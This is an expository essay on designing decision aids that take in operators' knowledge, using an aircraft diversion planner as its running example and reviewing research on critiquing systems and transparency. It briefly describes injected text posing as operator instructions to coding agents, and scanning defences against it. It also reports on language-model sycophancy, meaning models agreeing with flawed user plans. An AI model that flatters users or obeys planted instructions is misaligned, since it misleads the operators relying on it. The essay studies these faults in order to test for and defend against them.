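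These corrections last because they change how the model treats future cases. They can lower accuracy on old test data, where the false clue still predicts the right answer, so a team needs test cases without the clue to tell whether the correction helped. The order in which people see a model's explanations might also influence their corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) examines these order effects within and between sessions.

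Some interfaces take the operator's input without changing the model. *ReasonX* (2026) lets users add and withdraw constraints on an explanation and describes this as a two-way flow of information. A user who wants to know what would have changed a decision can rule out impossible changes and get a more useful answer. The decision stays the same, and such an interface should make that clear to operators who think they have corrected it.

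### Models built on concepts that people can edit

Another approach is to build the model around values that a person can correct. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks in two stages. For knee X-rays, the first stage estimates clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and the second predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone:

image → concepts → prediction

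A radiologist who sees that the estimate for bone spurs is wrong can replace it, and the second stage then recalculates the severity. This is the same operation as correcting Denver's hospital from 0.6 to 0.95. The correction applies only to that X-ray, and the next one goes through the same faulty first stage unless someone retrains it. In the experiment, predictions improved as more concepts received their correct values, but the researchers took those values from the data set instead of asking doctors for them.

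Each concept value must also represent only what its label describes. During training, the first stage can encode extra information about the answer in a value labelled "bone spurs". If a doctor then enters the correct value, the second stage loses information it had been using, and the prediction could get worse. A tester can look for this by entering correct values in known cases. Operators also can't enter a concept that the system doesn't include, such as the crew at the gate, just as fog couldn't be entered in the drone planner.

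### Instructions, memory and plans in AI agents

Operators of language-model agents can write down what they know in ordinary language. Coding agents, which change software on a user's behalf, read instruction files such as AGENTS.md. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files serve as a long-term memory, so developers don't have to explain the same architecture, test commands and conventions in every session.

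This convenience blurs the differences between the four kinds of input. A single file may contain a fact ("the tests are slow"), a limit ("never edit the payment code") and a priority ("prefer short functions"), and the same model interprets them all as text. The model will probably follow the limit most of the time. If breaking it would do serious harm, the designer should enforce it with a permission check outside the model.

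*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed context files well and did more testing and exploring as a result, but their performance did not improve significantly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness in three Python projects, though its data could not rule out a gain smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. In that study, one way of selecting context reduced wasted test runs. Its files held mostly general guidance on style and architecture, much of which an agent could probably work out from the code. A fact the agent cannot discover, such as a customer's deadline, might help more, but these experiments did not test that.

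If a dispatcher mentions that Denver's heart unit is closed tonight and the assistant saves this to memory, it turns a fact about one case into a lasting correction. The safer default is to let such facts expire and to ask before keeping one.

Before acting, many agents can write out a plan for the user to edit. This catches mistakes early, but if the user only deletes a step, the agent doesn't learn why it was wrong and may include it in the next plan. People may also overestimate what their edits achieved. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system a team activity, inspected what it had learned and corrected it. Most made only one correction, and 18 found correcting it easy. The learned programs became about 17 per cent more complete, but the 7 per cent gain in correctness could be due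 to chance.

### Whether operators' knowledge improves the result

This all assumes that operators know something useful. Business forecasting is a good test, because companies routinely let staff adjust a computer's sales forecast and later learn the actual sales. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four.

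Large adjustments to forecasts tended to improve them, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who cuts a forecast by half probably knows that a customer has cancelled, but one who adds 3 per cent may just be tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism. Operators' input is therefore most useful when it is based on specific news, and asking for a reason may discourage small adjustments made without one.

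People are also more willing to use a system they can adjust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people forecast students' test results and chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. Letting them move a forecast by two percentile points was enough to increase their use of the algorithm, and allowing larger changes made little difference.

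That finding shows designers that a small amount of control can keep people from abandoning a good system. But if a nearly useless control satisfies people, their satisfaction doesn't show that the system has taken in what they know. A two-point allowance would not have let the pilot correct the value for Denver's hospital from 0.6 to 0.95. It suits an operator who has only a hunch, but an operator with a checkable fact needs to be able to enter it in full.

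An airline can check the entered facts, but it can't use the forecasters' method of checking, because when a flight lands in Denver, no one learns what would have happened in Cheyenne. If pilots' reports about hospitals prove right 95 per cent of the time and their reports about runways 60 per cent, the planner should give more weight to the reports about hospitals.

### Checks on what operators enter

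Pilots repeat a controller's clearance aloud so that the controller can catch a mistake, and a planner can do the same with an entry. A good read-back gives the system's interpretation and the effect:

> Denver's medical care score was changed from 0.6 to 0.95 because its heart unit is open. The change applies only to this flight. Denver now ranks first, with an overall score of 0.89 against 0.78 for the next option. It will stay first as long as its medical care score is above 0.77.

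Because of the last sentence, the pilot doesn't have to defend 0.95 as a precise value. With the original weights, Denver and Cheyenne tie when 0.6 × care + 0.32 = 0.78, which puts care at about 0.77, so the pilot only needs to be confident that the hospital rates clearly above that.

An entry needs an author and a time, like any fact with a provenance record, plus a scope and an expiry. The scope determines whether it applies to this flight, all flights tonight or every future case. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows how software can handle scope. One agent merges instructions at three levels, from global to project, and several load a subfolder's instructions only when the agent reads files there. A planner could likewise apply a note about Denver's hospital only to medical diversions. A report about a waiting crew might expire after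 an hour unless someone renews it. If its expiry changes the ranking, the planner has to tell the pilot.

New entries can contradict old ones or the system's own data. *Talking Back* (2025) describes "skeptical learning", in which a system questions an example that seems to conflict with a similar earlier one. The user can then withdraw or revise either example. The paper suggests that the user could also explain the difference, for instance by saying that one property is much larger in the new case. Suppose a dispatcher gives Denver's hospital a value of 0.4, and an hour later a pilot gives it 0.95. The explanation might be that the dispatcher's patient had burns and the pilot's has chest pains. In that case both values are right, and the planner needs a separate value for each condition.

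Without such a check, the person and the machine may keep counteracting each other without correcting the error. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, call this a tug-of-war and cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. An automatic system wrongly registered that the nose was too high and kept pushing it down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The designers had not built the system to detect this conflict. Repeated opposition from an operator is evidence that one side has a wrong fact, so the system should check its sensors and, if there is time, ask the operator.

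False entries can also come from outsiders. An agent that reads web pages, messages or shared files may find text written to look like an instruction from its operator. To guard against this, one coding agent in *Harness Engineering* uses a project's instruction files only if the user has marked the folder as trusted. Another scans each file for known attack patterns and blocks the whole file if it finds one. Scanning can miss an attack in new wording, and blocking a whole file also discards its legitimate instructions, so the agent should at least tell the operator when it blocks a file.

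For a diversion planner, restricting who can enter which information is the stronger protection. The pilot of a flight can add facts about that flight at once, because a delay could harm the passenger. A change to the hospital database affects every later flight, so it can wait until a second person confirms it with the hospital. Until then, other crews can see it marked as "reported by a pilot, unconfirmed".

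## Letting the operator propose a solution for the system to evaluate

A planner can accept every fact the pilot enters and still not evaluate the pilot's own plan. Suppose the pilot wants to reach Denver by passing south of the storms. This plan combines an airport, a route and an assumption about the weather, and the planner may never have evaluated that combination. The pilot could correct the value for Denver's hospital and still not know whether the plan would work.

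A 2003 report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems, which take in a problem and the user's partial or finished solution and return a critique. According to the report, these systems can operate with limited knowledge, which makes them suitable for work that is too open-ended to model completely. For example, a program that has data only on runway lengths and the aircraft's landing distance can't choose an airport, but it can warn a pilot who has chosen one with too short a runway.

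### The exchange, step by step

A full exchange has six steps, and each requires something different from the system (the examples are illustrative):

| Step | What the system needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator states a proposal | A way to enter an incomplete plan, by drawing, choosing from lists or typing | Denver, south of the storms |
| The system restates it | A translation into its own variables, with every gap it filled | Denver, 20 miles south of the storms (distance assumed) |
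| It checks feasibility | A test of the plan against each absolute limit | Enough fuel, with 1,900 pounds above the reserve |
| It scores the plan | The factors and weights it uses for its own options | 0.77, against 0.87 for Cheyenne |
| It names the strongest objection | A comparison that shows what costs the plan most | The storms may drift into the gap |
| It offers a repair | A search for better plans close to the original | Pass 40 miles south, which scores 0.83 |

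The fourth step can be difficult because some planners can only generate options. They discard weak candidates early, without fully scoring them. To evaluate the pilot's plan, a planner must be able to score any plan, including one it would have discarded.

If the plan breaks an absolute limit, that is the strongest objection, whatever the scores. Otherwise the planner can compare the proposal with the best alternative, factor by factor:

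cost of a factor = weight × (alternative's value − proposal's value)

| | Weight | Cheyenne | Denver, 20 miles south | Cost to the Denver plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Time | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Distance from storms | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Overall | | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The storms account for nearly all of the difference, so the planner looks for a change that raises the value for storms. Passing 40 miles south raises it to 0.85 and lowers the value for time to 0.65, which brings the plan's score to 0.83. The pilot also needs to see that Cheyenne still scores higher. But the repair should keep the pilot's idea, because changing Denver to Cheyenne would only repeat the planner's own recommendation.

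Sometimes the planner lacks the data to evaluate part of a proposal, as when the pilot suggests a military airfield whose medical facilities are missing from the database. The planner can calculate the airfield's score with both the worst and best possible values for medical care. It shouldn't treat the missing value as zero, or fill in an average without telling the pilot. If the airfield has 0.9 for time and 0.8 for distance from storms, its overall score lies between 0.51 and 0.91, and it scores higher than Cheyenne only if its medical care is better than Cheyenne's, which is 0.9. The planner can therefore suggest that the pilot ask over the radio whether the medical care there is better than in Cheyenne.

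Other proposals depend on something the planner doesn't account for, such as the crew waiting at the gate. The planner can still check the fuel and the runway, but it should list what it left out. Otherwise, a pilot might take the lack of an objection as approval.

### Who should go first

In the exchange above, the operator proposes a solution first. The system can instead recommend an option and let the operator respond, as most decision aids do, or present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

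The best-documented comparison of the first two comes from flight planning. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave each of 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version. The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to decide what to do about bad weather on four flights.

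- In the first version, pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- The second version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The third version had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case began.

| Flight | Pilots who... | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
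|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | took the computer's route, close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | missed the faster northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | took a poor route between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | took the shorter route, in the direction the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the first flight, every pilot went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched kept farther away from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues traced this to the sketching tool, which made pilots build the route one leg at a time. These pilots zoomed in on the point where the route turned south and saw how close the next leg came to the storm. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine. All of these routes were acceptable, so the result shows a difference in how pilots thought about the forecast but no harm from the computer's suggestion.

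The second flight shows that pilots who propose a route unaided can choose a poor one. The storm looked smaller to the south, so four of the pilots who sketched a route went that way, into headwinds. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the ten pilots never opened the wind map.

Layton and colleagues chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's suggestion was bad. The computer treated the forecast as certain and routed the aircraft between two severe storms that could easily have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion took it, compared with one of the ten who sketched. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten, so the results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the design led 40 per cent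 of pilots to choose a poor plan. That figure also includes pilots who might have chosen the plan without the suggestion, as one of the ten who sketched did.

Nine of the ten pilots given the automatic suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. But several noticed moderate turbulence late on the western route, rejected it for that reason alone and fell back on the suggested route without examining it as critically. One later told the researchers that he would have preferred the western route. A designer who only counted the alternatives these pilots explored would have mistaken this for independent thinking.

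On this flight, one of the pilots who sketched flew east around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than necessary. Another chose the dangerous route without any help, by picking the best-looking next leg at each point and never comparing whole routes.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, added 27 dispatchers to the 30 pilots. They concluded that a computer's suggestion early in a person's own work can change how the person assesses the situation and weighs the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence the person toward a poor decision. Delaying the suggestion until the person asks for it may not be enough to prevent this, since three of the ten pilots who had to request a route on the third flight also took the bad one.

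Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer find the best route of each kind, for example one north and one south of the storm, and let the pilot compare them. This would keep pilots from missing the headwinds and require them to look at the weather to choose. The researchers did not test the proposal, and warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

The fourth flight shows that some proposals can't be checked against a correct answer. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2 per cent more fuel, but it was safer if the storm moved north-east as forecast. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra safety was worth the added time and fuel. A critic that marked them down for fuel would be enforcing its designers' preference. It could instead show them how much more time and fuel the safer route would take and let them decide.

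### A critic in the blood bank

Hospital laboratories provide better evidence for critiquing. Before some transfusions, a technologist has to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood by testing it against red cells from several donors. The pattern of reactions rules some antibodies out and points to others. A missed antibody can lead to a dangerous transfusion.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who worked through four cases with a critiquing system and technologists who had no decision support. With the critiquing system, the technologist did the analysis while the computer checked for errors and gave feedback along the way. The group with the system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < .000005). They also tended to do better on a case that the computer's knowledge did not fully cover, the kind of case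 in which the flight-planning computer misled pilots.

Guerlain and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people who have already analysed the reactions have a basis for judging the computer's comment, while people given a finished answer must first reconstruct the analysis. This is plausible, but the experiment compared using a critic with having no help, so it can't show that a critic is better than a recommendation.

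A second experiment comes closer to that comparison. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study from the 1990s that the journal later put online. The 32 certified technologists used one version of the system that could complete parts of the analysis when asked, and another that critiqued the analysis they did themselves. The first version led to 29 per cent more errors than the second.

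These results may not carry over fully to diversions. Antibody identification has a right answer and an established procedure, so a critic can check each step as the technologist takes it. A pilot choosing an airport follows fewer fixed steps, so the critic may have nothing to check until the pilot has a complete plan. By then, the pilot may be attached to it.

### Evidence without a recommendation

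*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes going further. Miller imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that current decision aids behave like Bluster, even when they explain their recommendations. If the pilot asks why the planner didn't choose Denver, it gives only reasons against Denver.

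Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. The system may help narrow down the options, but it doesn't recommend one. It provides evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to consider, and explains the trade-offs between options. He bases this on research into expert decision-making, in which people use intuition to arrive at a few likely options and then test them one by one. Good decision-makers look for evidence both for and against an option.

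When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But they were listening to an argument for Prudence, so their show of hands is poor evidence of what operators want at work. Miller himself cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). One of their methods was to make people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. Such methods slightly reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least.

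One way to build an evaluative system uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. It measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of 1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. Suppose the pilot's hypothesis is that the approach to Denver will still be open on arrival, and the odds are even to begin with:

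| Evidence | Ratio of probabilities | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft have just landed | 8 | +3 |
| The latest radar shows the storm slowing | 2 | +1 |
| The forecast has it reaching the airport | 1/4 | −2 |
| Together | 4 | +2 |

The total of +2 makes the odds 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance that the approach will be open. The separate weights also show the pilot which evidence matters most and which evidence counts against the plan. As with repeated reports, the total is too high or too low if the pieces of evidence overlap, for example because the forecast already used the radar image.

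Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach on people. Those who saw the evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received a recommendation, or an explanation without a recommendation. They were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to go against the AI when it was right. That is acceptable if accuracy still rises, though an airline might disagree if the few extra mistakes were dangerous.

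*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to images, with a tool that breaks a photograph of a skin lesion into recognisable concepts and shows how each one counts for or against a possible diagnosis. A doctor who suspects melanoma can look at the evidence for that diagnosis without first seeing a diagnosis from the software.

A display can reveal the system's recommendation without stating it. If it adds up the weights for Cheyenne and Denver, the pilot only has to see which total is larger. A designer who wants the pilot to form a view first has to withhold the totals too, or show evidence only for the option the pilot has selected. Safety warnings, such as a runway closure at Denver, still have to appear immediately.

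Language models allow a looser version, in which the assistant comments on a person's written reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants on an investment task. One recommended investments, while the other responded to the participant's own rationale and built on it. The assistant that responded to rationales fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that made recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. People who only receive comments on their own plans may never learn of other options.

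### The case against proposing first

Forming a proposal takes time, so Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes that leave the decision-maker time to explore. A sick passenger an hour from the nearest hospital may fit that description, but smoke in the cabin doesn't. In a fire, the planner should show its best airport immediately. For each of NASA's plays, the preset packages for particular events, the designer can decide in advance whether the pilot or the planner proposes first, so that the pilot doesn't have to decide this in an emergency.

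Asking for a proposal works less well with novices, who may have nothing worth proposing. The pilots who missed the headwinds were experienced, and a newcomer would presumably miss more. The system could instead show a novice two or three different candidates, unranked, and ask for a choice and a reason before it comments. In training, where no one urgently needs a hospital, it could ask for a proposal from scratch, because operators who never practise forming one will probably get worse at judging the planner's.

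Operators can also become attached to their own ideas. Sketching protected most pilots from the computer's bad route, but not the pilot who built the same route leg by leg. A critic that only repairs a proposal would make this attachment worse, because each repair makes a mediocre plan a little more convincing. The fourth step in the exchange therefore compares the proposal with the planner's best option, so that a pilot who has improved the Denver plan from 0.77 to 0.83 still sees Cheyenne at 0.87.

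One way the critic can be wrong is by objecting to a good plan. Suppose 10 out of every 100 proposals are flawed, and the critic catches 8 of these but also objects to 9 of the 90 sound ones. More than half of its 17 objections are then mistaken, even though it judges about nine in ten proposals correctly. Operators will soon learn to ignore it. Designers can limit the damage by having the critic interrupt only for serious flaws and give the fact behind each objection, such as "runway closed since 18:10", so that the pilot can check it quickly.

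The critic may also miss a flaw, as it would have with the other two flawed plans in this example. A pilot is likely to be more confident in a plan after the critic finds nothing wrong with it. The blood-bank technologists did fairly well on cases their critic's knowledge didn't cover, but they had done the analysis themselves and knew the procedure. An operator who suggests a rough idea and waits for the critic's evaluation has left the analysis to the machine, just as if it had made the recommendation.

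### Language models that agree too easily

A language model makes the first steps of the exchange much easier because the pilot can describe a plan in ordinary words. But it may evaluate the plan poorly because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. This comes partly from training, because developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right.

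Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when they claimed to dislike it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. An airline that tuned a planning assistant on pilots' ratings could make the same mistake.

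The most relevant tests of a system that critiques proposals use plans or claims with a known flaw. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered theorems from recent mathematics competitions to make them false, then asked language models to prove them. The best model they tested, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time. Changing the prompt and training further on examples reduced the problem substantially but did not remove it. Models have since improved a great deal at mathematics, and a diversion is a different kind of task, so the figure is weak evidence of how a current model would treat a pilot's plan. But the result shows that a model able to solve hard problems can still fail to challenge the way a user has posed one.

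The most dependable protection is to give the model less to decide. If ordinary software checks the fuel and runway and calculates the scores, the model only has to describe the results, and a tester can compare its description with the numbers. When the model has to use its own judgement, the system can hide whose plan it is. If the operator says "I've decided on Denver", the system can submit Denver and Cheyenne as two unlabelled options, then repeat the request with the order reversed. It can also ask for the strongest objection before asking for an overall opinion. Telling the model to be tough is riskier because it may invent objections to good plans.

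A team can test for sycophancy by taking proposals with a planted flaw, such as a closed runway or too little fuel, and submitting each one in several versions:

| Version | What changes | What a good critic does |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The proposal has no author | Finds the flaw |
| Own plan | The pilot presents it as a firm decision | Finds the same flaw |
| Pressure | The pilot insists, without giving a reason | Keeps the objection |
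| New fact | The pilot reports that the runway has reopened | Withdraws the objection, or asks for confirmation |
| Sound plan | The team removes the flaw | Raises no serious objection |

The difference between the first two versions measures sycophancy. If the model misses the flaw in 12 of 100 neutral proposals, and in 30 of the same 100 when the pilot claims them, then 12 of those misses are ordinary error and the other 18 come from attributing the proposals to the pilot. Better data might reduce the ordinary error but would probably not affect the sycophancy.

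The last two versions test for the opposite fault, which is a model that objects to everything or never revises its objections. Such a model would easily pass the first three versions but would be useless to a pilot who has information the model lacks. The team should run each version several times, because a model's answers vary, and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier updates the model. It should also count dangerous flaws separately, because a model that approves one closed runway has failed even if it catches every bumpy route.

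## Testing the system with operators

Testing a language model for sycophancy shows how the model responds to a flawed plan, but not what the pilot does next. To find that out, a team has to watch operators use the system and compare what they understood and decided with the actual situation.

### Measuring understanding, decisions and recovery

The most direct way to test situation awareness is to pause the task and question the operator. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher stops the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions with known answers. For the diversion planner, the researcher might ask which airport it recommends, why that airport ranks above Denver and what the weather will be at the recommended airport on arrival. These questions cover what the system is doing, why, and what comes next, so a low score on one points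 to the part of the display that needs work. Pauses disrupt the task, so the team should measure decision times in scenarios without them.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier than pausing the task to question them, but it seems to measure something different, perhaps their confidence in their awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment that used both methods. Awareness improved with transparency when measured by the questions, but not when measured by the ratings. The confidence explanation would also fit NASA's drone pilots, who rated their awareness about the same whether or not they had missed a failing battery.

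The team can also repeat the prediction test from the early interviews, in which operators say which airport the planner will choose. The score needs a baseline, because if the planner picks the nearest airport in 70 of 100 cases, a pilot who always predicts the nearest will be right 70 per cent of the time. It also helps to ask operators where the planner is likely to be wrong, since a pilot needs to know that to decide when to check. Researchers often skip this kind of test. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies built on the assumption that transparency improves operators' mental models, and none had tested that assumption directly.

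Testers should report decision times separately for good and bad advice. A pilot who accepts a good recommendation sooner has saved time, but one who is quicker to accept a recommendation to use a closed runway has probably checked less.

Most researchers measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index. People rate six aspects of the task, such as mental demand and frustration, from 0 to 100, then choose the more important aspect in each of 15 pairs to set the weights for the total score. The total can be misleading. In one of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency raised workload mainly through the rating for physical demand, and the researchers suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort. A second task, such as answering radio calls, provides a check that doesn't depend on ratings, because pilots answer more slowly when they have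 less attention to spare.

To test recovery, the team makes the system fail partway through a scenario. The team then records how soon the operator notices, whether the operator identifies what failed, and how good the resulting decision is. A frozen weather feed that still looks current is a harder test than a blank screen.

The team should also test how well people manage after the system is taken away. Patton and colleagues had 126 people try to identify a hostile ship in eight rounds without an aid, 16 with one and two more without it. Participants did worse in the last two rounds than in the first eight, so practising with the aid had not taught them to do the task alone. In those last rounds, participants who had seen written reasons for the aid's choices got 50 per cent right and the others got 39 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

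### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Its designers change the display and test it again on equivalent cases (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 16 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) |
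| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 80 |

The designers could truthfully report that correct decisions rose from 78 to 80, but operators now catch four of the planner's errors, down from six. By this measure, operators using the redesigned display do no better than someone who accepts everything without looking, who would also make 80 correct decisions.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on what each mistake costs. If rejecting a right recommendation costs 1 and accepting a wrong one costs k, then

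cost before = 8 + 14k

cost after = 4 + 16k

The redesign is better only if k is less than 2. For some errors k is probably far above 2, because accepting a bad airport could mean arriving at a closed runway, while rejecting a good one usually means flying to the second-best airport.

A measure from signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to say yes:

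d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. An operator who can't tell good advice from bad has a d′ of 0. In the example, d′ goes from 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 to 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80, so operators have become hardly any better at judging the planner. The main change is that they accept more of its recommendations, 92 instead of 86.

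The drop from six errors caught to four could also easily be chance. A team would need about 290 wrong recommendations for each version of the display to have an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real fall from 30 to 20 per cent, even if every decision were independent. This is one reason studies so often find an effect on acceptance but none on rejection.

In the table, every rejection of a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision. A real test should also score the airport the pilot chose instead, since it might be worse than the one recommended.

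### Why liking and stated trust are weak evidence

In an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016), which Bhaskara summarises, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while a software agent suggested route changes. One version of the agent gave only the suggestion, a second added the reason, such as dense fog, and a third also added how long ago the fog had been reported. Participants using the second version accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than those using either of the others. They also gave the lowest usability ratings and trust scores, though the difference in trust was significant only in comparison with the third version. A team choosing a display by these ratings would have rejected the version that led to the fewest wrong acceptances.

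Trust can also rise without any change in performance. Patton and colleagues found that people who saw written reasons rated their trust in the aid at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who did not, but were no more accurate. When the aid was wrong, they followed it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found instead that a fuller display helped people use good advice but did not change their stated trust.

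*Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found the same gap across many experiments. People who said they trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. Varying the automation's reliability affected stated trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence.

Ratings are still useful because a pilot who hates a display may switch it off, and complaints often point to a fault that someone can fix. NASA's pilots and dispatchers preferred the new version of the planner by a wide margin, but the studies did not establish whether it led to better diversions.

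### What happens when a system shows more of its reasoning

Mercado and colleagues (2016) obtained the result that designers hope for. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative. Sometimes B was better. Bhaskara reports how often people made the right choice with each display. The last column is a rough calculation from those averages:

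| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 |

Unlike the operators in the invented example, these people became much better at telling good advice from bad. Reasons helped them judge both kinds of advice. Statements of uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, helped mainly when the advice was bad. Decision time and workload did not change significantly.

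Later experiments gave less clear results. Stowers and colleagues (2016) used a similar task and reported the most correct acceptances with the fullest display, but did not publish the statistics needed to tell whether the difference was real. Wright and colleagues found that adding the age of a report cancelled the benefit of giving a reason. They thought the age created ambiguity because people couldn't tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still accurate.

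Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) paused a simulation to question people who were monitoring a robotic squad member. People understood the robot's reasoning and the likely outcomes best when the display included predicted outcomes but not uncertainty. The version that also showed uncertainty did not score significantly better than the simpler displays, which Bhaskara takes as a sign of too much information. The evidence for overload is weak, though, because that version did not score significantly worse than the best one either.

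Van de Merwe and colleagues looked at 17 experiments, published from 2014 onwards, in fields where safety is critical. They sorted them by what the operator had to do:

| Operator's job | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better choices, no change in workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with lower workload |
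| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear, with little data on performance |

The review fairly describes the overall trend as beneficial, but the evidence is uneven. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants each, and 12 studies used students or other people who did not do the job professionally. Only five measured all three of awareness, workload and performance. Many reported too few statistics for the reviewers to combine the results into a single estimate.

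According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a later review by Bhaskara and colleagues also concluded that transparency generally helps. The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which covered both normal operation and automation failures, found that transparency led to large gains in accuracy and made people depend more on automation. Greater dependence improves results when the automation handles a case better than the person would, and worsens them when it doesn't.

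In the reliability experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice*, the fuller display raised correct acceptance from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time for correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Participants also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate, so lucky choices did not count. However, the fuller display did not improve rejection of wrong advice. With it, people rejected 76 per cent of wrong recommendations from the aid that was reliable on 65 per cent of missions, but only 65 per cent of those from the aid that was reliable on 90 per cent.

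*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra information helps without a recommendation. Each of 142 students received one of three amounts of information about the same kind of mission, and completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. More information led to faster decisions, but it significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it. Recommendations made people more accurate overall but worse at noticing when the information was wrong. This complicates the case for showing operators evidence without a recommendation, which may help them notice bad data but led to less accurate choices overall in this experiment.

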